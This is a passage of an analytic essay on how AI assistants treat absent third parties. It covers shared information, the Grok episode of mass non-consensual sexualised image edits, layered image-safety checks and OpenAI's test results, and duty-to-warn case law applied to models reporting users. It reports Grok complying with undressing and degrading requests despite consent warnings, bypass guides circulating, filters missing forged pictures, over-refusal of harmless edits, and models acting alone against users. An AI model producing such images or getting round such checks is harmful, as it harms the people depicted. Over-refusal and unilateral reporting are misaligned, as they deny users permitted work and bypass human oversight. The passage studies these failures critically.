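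Chat logs are shared in a different way. If a friend writes "you hurt me last night", the message is about both people, and the user has a strong claim to ask for advice on it. If the friend writes about her miscarriage, the user has the message but it isn't about them. People show difficult messages to someone they trust, so asking an assistant how to reply fits a familiar norm, but asking it to turn a year of the friend's messages into a public post does not. An assistant should therefore consider where the information will go next as well as whether the user already has it. OpenAI's exception for user-supplied material mostly leaves out where the information will go.

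Group photographs fit the genetic model least well. In genetics, the absent person usually receives the information, which may save her life, whereas when a user edits an office photograph, the absent person is shown to others. Parker and Lucassen's argument from fairness supports giving Ben a copy of the photograph but not letting a colleague alter it, just as a right to see the balance of a joint account would not by itself permit someone to empty it.

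The French rule that one relative's agreement is enough would also work badly for photographs. A relative who refused the test can benefit from the result or try to ignore it. If one person in a group photograph could approve an edit for everybody, the others would be left with a picture they never wanted and would seldom gain from it. A disclosure passes on a fact that was already true of the relative, whereas an edit can show something false.

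### The five edits under this view

The photographer or anyone in the photograph can reasonably ask for Edit 1. A brighter copy takes nothing away from the others, as long as the assistant does not change their skin colour.

This view is most useful for Edit 2. Under the permission view, the stranger had little basis for complaint. Under the shared-information view, the photograph is partly a record of the stranger's evening, and removing the stranger destroys their part of it. The assistant can still make a tidier copy for the user's wall if the original survives. It should refuse if the user wants to replace the only copy in an office archive, or to use the edited version as evidence that the stranger was never there.

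The view adds little to common sense about the silly hat. Colleagues often share jokes in leaving cards, and Ben will be the main recipient, so this edit comes closer than most to doing something for the person it depicts. A hat that mocked hair loss he had mentioned to the user in confidence would be different, because it would reveal a private fact to the office.

Contextual integrity explains why Ben's own beach photographs do not settle whether the new swimwear picture is acceptable. He showed them to friends in a setting where swimwear is normal, and his colleagues would see the new picture at work. But the picture would convey little real information about his body, because the editor would have to invent most of it. Ben's objection that nobody asked him fits the case better than a claim to shared information.

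The faked picture of Ben napping contains no true information for anyone to share. If Ben had really fallen asleep and the user had photographed him, the manager might have a legitimate reason to know, and Ben would have a strong claim to see the photograph and answer it. He would need that chance even more if the picture were forged, but the assistant should not make the forgery for the manager at all.

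## Whether a list of forbidden edits protects the people depicted

A company can protect depicted people by listing the pictures its assistant must never make and enforcing that list. The fixed-limits view depends on such a list, and supporters of weighing interests also rely on one for the most serious edits. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the chatbot Grok made so many sexualised pictures of other people that the episode has become the main evidence about how well these lists work.

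### How the Grok episode unfolded

Grok, developed by xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), has a public account on the social network X. A user could reply to someone else's photograph, mention Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. According to a lawsuit covered by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, all users got Grok's image tools in December 2025.

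Many users asked Grok to undress strangers. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. These figures include people who were only asking Grok a question, but "her", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common words in the image requests.

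Interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose companies run both X and Grok, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Some of the women depicted found the pictures and objected. One wrote "I didn't give you my permission" after Grok had already published the picture.

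On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying users. The number of pictures fell sharply, though Virginia's attorney general argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". About a week later, X announced that it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. SpaceDaily reported that X also promised to block such pictures where they are illegal, but did not make clear which places it meant.

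Conger and colleagues found that after the new restriction, Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restriction did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok made sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Reuters could not tell whether the rate fell because of a change to Grok or by chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. Grok also complied with a prompt almost identical to Edit 4, which described a shy colleague who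 would hate to see himself in a bikini and said the picture was for sharing around the office as a joke.

In June, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating openly.

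### Counting the pictures

Three groups estimated what share of Grok's pictures were sexual. Bouchaud, a researcher at the European organisation AI Forensics, had one of Google's Gemini models classify the pictures and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in the pictures and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, then reviewed a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, used AI to help classify a random sample.

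| Source | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |

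Conger and colleagues' share is lower partly because they counted only women and chose a conservative estimate. It implies 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, while the Center's share implies about 3 million in eleven. In a separate count over 24 hours in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day, similar to the average of 200,000 a day in Conger and colleagues' estimate.

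None of these studies measured consent. Some users presumably wanted pictures of themselves, and others may have uploaded photographs that already showed swimwear. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's sample, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

The figures for children are easy to misread. About 2% of Bouchaud's images showed somebody who appeared to be 18 or younger, but not all of these were sexualised. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its random sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that number is an extrapolation, and the Center's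 definition of a sexualised image is not a legal test. Still, 101 images are far too many to dismiss as flukes.

### What regulators and courts have done

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok within days of the paywall, and Malaysia lifted its block after X announced the wider restrictions. Investigations have taken much longer. France opened one on 2 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened another on 12 January into whether X had protected people from illegal content and children from harmful content. In February, Ofcom concluded that xAI itself fell outside the investigation because British law limits the regulator's power over pictures that standalone chatbots create, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that in October the regulator set aside the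 questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom had not yet made even a provisional finding.

The European Commission announced its investigation of X on 26 January, and Vergnolle still treated it as undecided on 3 December. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the fine was for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks.

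California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered X and Grok to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. The office later told Reuters that the investigation was "still very much underway". Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. xAI replies that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the authorities should prosecute those people. In July it had sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was also facing lawsuits seeking to hold it responsible.

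The Grok episode gives absent people little reason to rely on companies, regulators and courts to act after a misuse. The British and EU investigations ran for months without a finding, though a picture takes only seconds to make and post. Supporters of fixed limits cite the possibility of such action when they argue that the assistant need not catch every misuse.

### Checks on the prompt, the upload and the output

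A rule against certain pictures protects people only once software applies it. OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes a system that checks each request at several points.

First, a language model reads the request before it reaches the image generator and refuses it if it violates policy. A second model, which can interpret both text and pictures, then checks the instruction together with any uploaded photograph, because "make the outfit smaller" is harmless if the photograph shows a teddy bear but not if it shows Ben. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it, which can catch problems the user never requested, such as the generator removing Ben's shirt because somebody asked for a beach background. OpenAI also monitors use afterwards.

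Each check can catch forbidden pictures that the others miss. If three checks each missed 10% of forbidden pictures, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1% would get through. In practice the mistakes overlap. The same model performs both of the later checks, and a picture with nothing visibly wrong may well pass every check.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI designed prompts to produce forbidden pictures and tested the system with them. Each prompt could lead to a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that reached the user. The first three columns below are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, and the last is for its predecessor.

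| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, including some depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

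OpenAI says that none of the differences between the old and new models in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant, including the apparent fourfold drop for sexual prompts. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193, with one failure for the new model and four for the old one. If so, the new model's true failure rate on such prompts could be anything from almost zero to nearly 3%. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users see forbidden pictures.

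The card has no separate result for real people. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" are part of the "Other" category, along with religious satire, attempts to trick the system, and several other things. The failure rate for people like Ben could therefore be much lower or higher than the reported 1.64%.

The card also doesn't measure how often the system blocks harmless edits. A system that refused every request would never show an unsafe picture, so it would get a perfect score in that column. Suppose users make a million requests, 1,000 of them for forbidden pictures, and the system gets 1% of each kind wrong. It would let through 10 forbidden pictures and refuse 9,990 harmless ones. It might be reasonable to accept those refusals in order to stop the other 990 forbidden pictures, but a company can't judge that without measuring both errors.

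Some evidence suggests that harmless edits are at risk. When Reuters tried its prompts on ChatGPT, it said in one refusal that editing someone's image without their consent violates ethical and privacy guidelines, "especially in a way that alters their clothing or appearance". Taken literally, that would rule out Ben's hat. ChatGPT may still allow such edits, since the reporters had asked for something much worse. A test of ordinary edits would settle the question.

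### What better enforcement would have fixed

Most of what went wrong with Grok can be explained by limits that its developer never built or did not enforce. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out that simple requests worked, so users did not need to trick Grok. According to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

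X's restrictions also made a difference. AI Forensics found that the share of pictures on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than 10% by 13–14 January. That was around the time X announced the wider block, so the paywall or earlier, unannounced changes may explain much of the fall. Either way, a company can quickly stop most of these pictures if it wants to.

However, the Reuters comparison was a fairly easy test for the rival assistants, because the reporters often said that the depicted person had not agreed or would be humiliated. A colleague who wanted a picture of Ben in swimwear would more likely say that Ben was in on the joke, and Reuters did not report how the rivals handled claims like that. A fixed rule against such pictures of real people avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the user says.

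X could also have allowed only the person who posted a photograph to edit it with Grok on the platform. Like X's blocking setting, this would not have stopped people from using another tool, but it would have prevented much of the casual abuse without anyone having to define "revealing".

### What a list leaves out

Users can get around even a well-enforced list by asking for whatever falls just outside it. After X blocked edits that put people in bikinis, Grok still put them in one-piece bathing suits. X could add those to the list, but then it would need to decide about gym clothes and evening dresses. Such a list can still help, just as speed limits save lives even though the exact limit is arbitrary. But a ban on bikinis does little for a woman whose colleagues pass around an edited picture of her in a leotard.

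Degrading edits need not be sexual. Bouchaud found users under one teenager's post asking Grok to turn her into "an obese orc with Down syndrome" and to dress her in an SS uniform, and Grok complied. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which may leave her in clothes that most people would consider modest. Banning hijab removal or orcs would be a poor remedy, because a woman may want to see herself without her hijab, and a fantasy fan may love being turned into an orc. A rule about content doesn't account for who asked for the picture, which can determine whether it is welcome or cruel.

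The EU's new ban shows how narrow a legal list can be. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider violates the ban if it intends its system to make such pictures, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safety measures. This gives companies a legal reason to install layered checks. But a picture of someone in a bikini may not show intimate parts, so the ban could miss many of the pictures in the January counts.

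On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to call the ban a failure, but fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover won't deter anyone unless regulators impose them.

Fixed limits therefore work best against pictures that almost nobody has a good reason to make without consent. Realistic nudity is the clearest case, and Edit 4 is close enough that a cautious company can reasonably forbid it too. For most other edits, the assistant needs to know something about the people involved.

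### Whether existing lists catch Edit 5

The picture of Ben asleep at his desk shows no nudity, so neither the EU ban nor X's rule on revealing clothing covers it. The wording of OpenAI's list does, since a forged picture that could get Ben fired is surely a "fabricated or compromising" depiction of a real person, but such a picture is hard to recognise.

The first check can catch the request if the user mentions the plan to fool a manager. Otherwise, the instruction looks innocent, the upload is an ordinary party photo, and the output shows a man napping. A stricter checking model would not help, because the plan does not appear in any of the three.

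A company could add realistic pictures of people misbehaving at work to its list. The list would then need to cover drinking, stealing from the till, and sitting in a café on a sick day, and it would also block much harmless teasing. Limiting such requests to obvious cartoons, the approach that follows from the weighing view, would protect Ben and restrict his friends less.

Marking AI-altered pictures can also help protect the people in them. OpenAI attaches metadata that records where an image came from and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind that is meant to make the origin harder to lose. If the manager checks the picture of Ben, these marks could reveal that AI had altered it. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method solves the problem, and these marks help only if the manager is suspicious enough to check. The manager wouldn't need to check if the image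 editor put a visible label on every realistic picture of a real person, although the user could try to crop the label out.

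## When an assistant or professional should warn someone outside the relationship

An assistant that refuses to fake the picture of Ben asleep at his desk has done him no harm. But Ben still doesn't know that a colleague is trying to get him into trouble, and finding out might help him a great deal. People who favour fixed limits think mostly about what an assistant must not do to him. Weighing everyone's interests seems to require more, because losing his job is just as bad for Ben whether the assistant made the picture or kept quiet about the plan.

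Courts have faced a similar question about therapists and doctors. A duty to warn is a professional's legal or moral obligation to alert someone other than the client or patient to a danger. It conflicts with confidentiality, and judges have disagreed about which of the two saves more lives.

### The Tarasoff case

The best-known ruling is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, decided with two psychiatrists that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital, and asked the campus police to help. Officers detained him, found him rational and released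 him when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior then told staff to destroy the records and make no further attempt to confine him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and killed her on 27 October.

Her parents sued. Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control somebody else's conduct or warn those it endangers. The judges called this rule "morally questionable" but noted that it has a practical basis, because when fifty people fail to rescue someone, it is hard to say which of them to blame. The exception is for people with a special relationship to either the dangerous person or the victim. The court held that the therapists qualified because they treated Poddar, even though Tatiana was a stranger to them. Other courts had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's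 family about a contagious disease.

A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must therefore take reasonable care to protect that person. This is a duty to protect, which might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court allowed the parents to amend their complaint and continue, but it did not find that Moore and his colleagues had been negligent. It also held that the police officers who had detained and released Poddar had no duty to warn Tatiana Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

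The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a bad outcome does not prove negligence. In this case, Poddar's therapists had predicted correctly. A mistaken warning does a patient much less harm than a mistaken confinement, and the majority was willing to accept some unnecessary warnings to save lives.

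On confidentiality, the majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." But it conceded that patients voice many threats and carry out few of them, and said therapists should not routinely pass threats on. They should disclose a confidence only when that is necessary to avert danger, and then as discreetly as they can.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists really had foreseen the killing. He would not have held anyone liable for failing to foresee a killing, because he thought that would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". He also doubted that therapists should have to do more than tell the police, as Moore had.

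### Clark's argument that silence saves lives

Justice Clark dissented, predicting that the new duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He argued that without confidentiality, some people would never seek help, others would hold back what the therapist most needs to hear, and those who did speak would lose the trust that makes therapy work. He also predicted that therapists who feared being sued would commit more harmless patients to hospital. Clark cited a study of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court ruling led to their transfer to ordinary hospitals, only seven did or threatened anything in the next year serious enough to send them back.

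The argument depends on how many patients make threats they never carry out. Suppose 10,000 patients voice threats, and with confidential treatment only 10 of them go on to kill. If warnings prevented half of those killings, a duty to warn would save five lives. But if the duty also undermined treatment for the other patients, and about one in 2,000 of them killed someone as a result, the gain would be cancelled. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rule that works in well-publicized cases could still increase deaths overall.

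The majority thought the forecast was speculative. Therapists had made a similar prediction about an earlier ruling on disclosure, and the judges saw no sign that it had come true. Clark's side could cite Poddar's own case. Max Siegel, a former president of the American Psychological Association, suggested in 1979 that if Moore had kept the secret, Poddar might have stayed in therapy and Tatiana might have lived. Nobody can test that, and it is just as easy to imagine that a phone call to Tatiana would have saved her.

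### Victims whom nobody named

In *Jablonski v. United States* (1983), a federal appeals court extended the duty to a victim whom the patient had not specifically threatened. Phillip Jablonski had threatened the mother of his partner, Melinda Kimball, and agreed to a psychiatric examination at a veterans' hospital. The doctors thought he was dangerous but saw no grounds for holding him. They did not request his old records, which described violence against his former wife. He killed Kimball soon afterwards. The court upheld the government's liability, reasoning that the records would have pointed to Kimball as the likely victim. Staff had suggested that she stay away from him, but the court considered this an inadequate warning.

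California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985 to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a state appeals court considered whether the patient must communicate the threat to the therapist directly. Geno Colello was distraught that his ex-girlfriend was seeing Keith Ewing. Colello's father told the therapist that his son was thinking of harming Ewing. Colello entered a hospital voluntarily, left soon afterwards, and killed Ewing and himself. The court held that a threat that a close relative passed on to help with the patient's treatment could trigger the duty.

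Each ruling makes sense on its facts, but together they require much more of therapists. After Tarasoff, a therapist had to act on what a patient said about someone identifiable. Later courts extended that duty to what old files and worried relatives could reveal. An assistant has no old hospital files to request, and if a user's father types into the conversation, it may not detect that the speaker has changed.

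### Warnings about inherited disease

Relatives of a patient with a dangerous gene may die if no one warns them, even though the patient isn't threatening anyone. In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), Heidi Pate learned that she had medullary thyroid cancer, which can be inherited, three years after doctors had treated her mother for it. She argued that an earlier test would probably have led to a cure. The Florida Supreme Court held that the doctors' duty could extend to a patient's children if the accepted standard of care existed partly for their benefit. It also held that doctors fulfill this duty by warning the patient, because confidentiality would usually prevent them from contacting the children and tracking relatives down would burden them too heavily.

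In *Safer v. Estate of Pack* (1996), a New Jersey appeals court declined to hold that telling the patient about a genetic risk would always be sufficient. Donna Safer was ten when her father died of colon cancer linked to an inherited condition that fills the bowel with polyps. At 36 she had the same cancer, and she sued the estate of her father's surgeon. The court allowed the case to proceed and required reasonable steps to get the information to those at risk. This is closer to the joint account model of genetic information. But the court left open what a doctor should do if the patient insists on silence.

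An English judge faced that problem in *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020). The claimant's father had killed her mother, and while he was detained in hospital, doctors found that he had Huntington's disease. Each child of a parent with this fatal brain disorder has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The claimant was pregnant, and her father refused to let the doctors tell her. She later discovered she had inherited the gene, and said she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known in time.

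The judge found that the clinicians at St George's owed the daughter a duty because of their close connection with her, which included family therapy she attended with her father. They had to balance her interest in knowing against his confidentiality and the public interest in keeping medical secrets. Her claim failed because responsible doctors could reasonably have decided either way, and because she had not proved that she would have had an abortion if she had been told. The ruling therefore requires clinicians to seriously consider an absent relative's interests but does not always require them to tell her.

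### Four conditions for a warning

These courts used different tests, but four conditions recur. The warning should concern an identifiable person, the harm should be serious, the warning should have a real chance of preventing it, and no less intrusive step should be enough. All four conditions were fairly clearly met in Tatiana's case once Poddar was free.

The genetic cases show that "preventing" can be hard to define. A warning could have helped Heidi Pate avoid cancer or catch it early. The daughter in the English case could do nothing to remove the gene, but knowing about it might have changed her decision about having a child. Her claim to a warning goes from weak to strong if the chance to plan a life counts as well as the prevention of illness. Counting both seems more faithful to her interests, provided she would want to know.

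The least intrusive step also depends on the source of the danger. If the source is a disease, a professional can usually start with the patient. Telling a cancer patient to warn her daughter is sensible, since most patients want to protect their children. But the professional may have to go straight to someone else if the danger comes from the patient's own intentions, since it would have been absurd to tell Poddar to warn Tatiana.

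### Whether duties to warn increase homicide

Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). American states adopted different rules at different times. By 2012, 33 states imposed a duty to warn through statutes or court rulings, 11 permitted warnings without requiring them, and six offered no legal guidance. Edwards used this variation to compare changes in homicide within states, controlling for fixed differences between them. He found that imposing a duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%.

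Clark's explanation could be right. Dangerous patients might avoid treatment or say less, and therapists might avoid dangerous patients. But Edwards measured statewide homicides, not individual patients, so the study cannot show that any killer avoided therapy because of the law. Homicide rates also rose and fell sharply in this period for other reasons, including the crack cocaine trade, which affected some states more than others. Econometricians have since shown that standard comparisons of this kind can mislead when places adopt a policy at different times and its effects change over the years.

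The size of the effect is surprising too. Suppose people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, commit a tenth of all homicides. For the total to rise by 5%, killings by that group would have to rise by half. This is possible, but it would be a remarkably large response to a rule many patients have never heard of. The study is better evidence that a duty to warn can cause hidden harm than that it raises homicides by exactly 5%. It gives lawmakers a reason to keep such duties narrow, since more reporting may not always make people safer.

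### Too many users and too little context

An assistant hears one side of the story and cannot check it. A user who types "I'm going to kill my brother" may be furious about a borrowed car, writing a play or testing the software. A therapist can notice the patient's manner, ask questions over several weeks and consult a colleague who knows the patient. The assistant may have only that one sentence, and relying on it is much riskier if the police are about to act on it.

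An assistant with more users will raise more false alarms. In an invented example, 100 of an assistant's 100 million users are planning a killing. Software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 99.9% of the false ones, which leaves 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones.

| Stage | People planning a killing | Other people | Share of cases that are real |
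|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by reviewers | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

If the model called the police about everyone the software flagged, more than 99.9% of the visits would be mistakes. Some of those mistakes could be dangerous, since armed officers would arrive at the home of someone they believed was planning a murder. Review is the main thing that makes the process tolerable. But if reviewers dismissed only 99% of the false flags, about 1,000 innocent people would still be referred, and only 7.5% of the referrals would be right.

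Clark's objection also applies here. Someone who is frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell an assistant what he would never tell a person. If he expects a visit from the police, he may say nothing, or use a model that runs on his own computer, where no one would be alerted. But a chatbot is not treating him, and the case for keeping the conversation private is weaker if the conversation is making him worse.

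### Raising the danger with the user

The least intrusive thing an assistant can do is talk to the user. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec listed advice that helps a user commit violence as one of the harms a model can cause simply by following instructions. It also included a rule that if someone was at imminent risk of injury or death, the assistant should try to prevent it by giving clear safety warnings and suggesting where to get help. OpenAI mostly had dangers to users themselves in mind, but the rule also covered users who threatened others. The assistant was not to jump to conclusions or overstep, for example by contacting the authorities without the user's explicit consent.

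A user who is planning a murder is very unlikely to consent to a call to the police, so in practice this rule stopped the model from reporting its own user. That could look like indifference to the victim, but the rule is easier to defend if people at the company can see the conversation and call the police themselves.

Talking to the user can help an absent person more than one might expect. Suppose a father tells an assistant that he has a BRCA1 variant and doesn't plan to tell his daughter. The assistant can explain why the result matters so much to her, ask what worries him about telling her, and offer to draft a letter. This is roughly what the Florida court expected of doctors. If he still won't tell her, the assistant has no good way to do more, and it shouldn't write to her behind his back.

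If a user is planning violence, the assistant can refuse to help, ask whether he is about to act, urge him to get away from the other person, and give him a crisis number. Danger can also emerge over time without being clear from any single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to help the model detect such risks.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. These measures stop the model from reinforcing the fixation, but they also remove any calming influence the conversation had. Clark feared a similar but larger loss in therapy.

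### When the company reviews the case

A company's staff, unlike its model, can look at earlier conversations, consult experts, check their judgement with one another and answer for the decision later. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems flag possible violations, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, pass it on for a fuller investigation or ban the user. If the conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Most bans involve only the company and the user.

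OpenAI published these rules after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to police, on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report, says that OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" for this.

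The province sued OpenAI and Altman in September. It alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation, which relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, remains unproved. If it is true, people at the company had noticed the danger, which would make the case more like Moore's, in which the therapists had already predicted the danger.

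The comparison is weaker in other respects. Bot Mutiny describes the flagged conversations only as being about gun violence, so it is unclear whether they pointed to a particular victim or school. It is also not obvious that a company's relationship with a user is close enough to create a legal duty, since the California court found no such relationship between Poddar and the officers who had held him in custody. Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts the staff reviewed that summer whose owners never hurt anybody.

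The eight months between the flag and the attack also show the problem with requiring a danger to be imminent. The requirement keeps idle talk away from the police, but it can also exclude people who plan for a long time. Banning the user does little to protect potential victims in the meantime, because she can go elsewhere and the company can no longer see what she writes. Under OpenAI's earlier policy, according to Gizmodo, a reviewer who found an imminent threat to others could report it. The April rules keep the word "imminent" but make the criteria flexible, so a user need not have stated the target, means and timing. This change seems sensible because a serious attacker may leave out those details.

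OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police or other authorities between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals concerned threats to particular people or led to charges. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but the total alone can't show this. It could reflect good detection, overcautious reviewers or more users.

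A Brazilian case shows what is at stake for both the user and the possible victim. Police accused a 36-year-old farmer of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now bans him from going near the boy. If the accusation is right, the referral may have saved a child who didn't know he was in danger. The man's lawyer denies the accusation and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is serious whether or not the accusation is true, because a violent message can mean something different if the model had just suggested a story about it.

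A company that reports people to the police should send enough of the conversation for the police to understand it, and leave out unrelated secrets. It should also publish how often its reports turn out to be wrong, because otherwise nobody outside the company can tell whether its threshold for reporting is too high or too low. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

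### When the model acts alone

The best argument for letting a model call for help by itself is speed. If a user writes that he is outside his wife's door with a gun, a reviewer who reads the message an hour later will be too late to help her. A model could also be the only one to notice the danger, especially if it works as an agent with access to email and a telephone.

But a model that could send the police to someone's home because of a message would be easy to abuse. People already make false emergency calls to send armed officers to an enemy's home, which is known as swatting. A jealous flatmate could do the same through the model with a few minutes at an unlocked laptop. A flaw in one model's judgement would also be repeated across millions of conversations, whereas an overcautious therapist can alarm only a limited number of families. And a model usually cannot stay on the phone with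 the emergency services, correct a mistake or testify in court about the conversation.

Anthropic's constitution reaches a similar conclusion about reporting misconduct. It accepts that an AI system might in principle be right to report severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, but tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. If human review is too slow for an emergency, the better remedy is to have a reviewer on duty who can answer within minutes. The model can alert that person through a channel that users know about, which largely limits its role to raising the alarm.

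Ben's case falls well below this threshold. He is easy to identify and his job matters, but the assistant can refuse to make the forgery and plainly tell the colleague who asked for it that Ben could lose his livelihood. Even if the assistant has access to the office email, it shouldn't write to Ben about the request. The colleague may have been showing off, or may drop the idea after the refusal, and Ben would be left with an accusation from a machine that neither of them could question properly.

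## How well current models treat people they hear about second-hand

Refusing to forge a picture of Ben takes little judgement. Most requests that involve an absent person are harder, because the assistant hears only the user's account of that person and has to decide how much of it to accept. The weighing view depends on models doing this reasonably well. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many models tend to side with the user, and the way companies train them may be part of the reason.

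### How training favours the user

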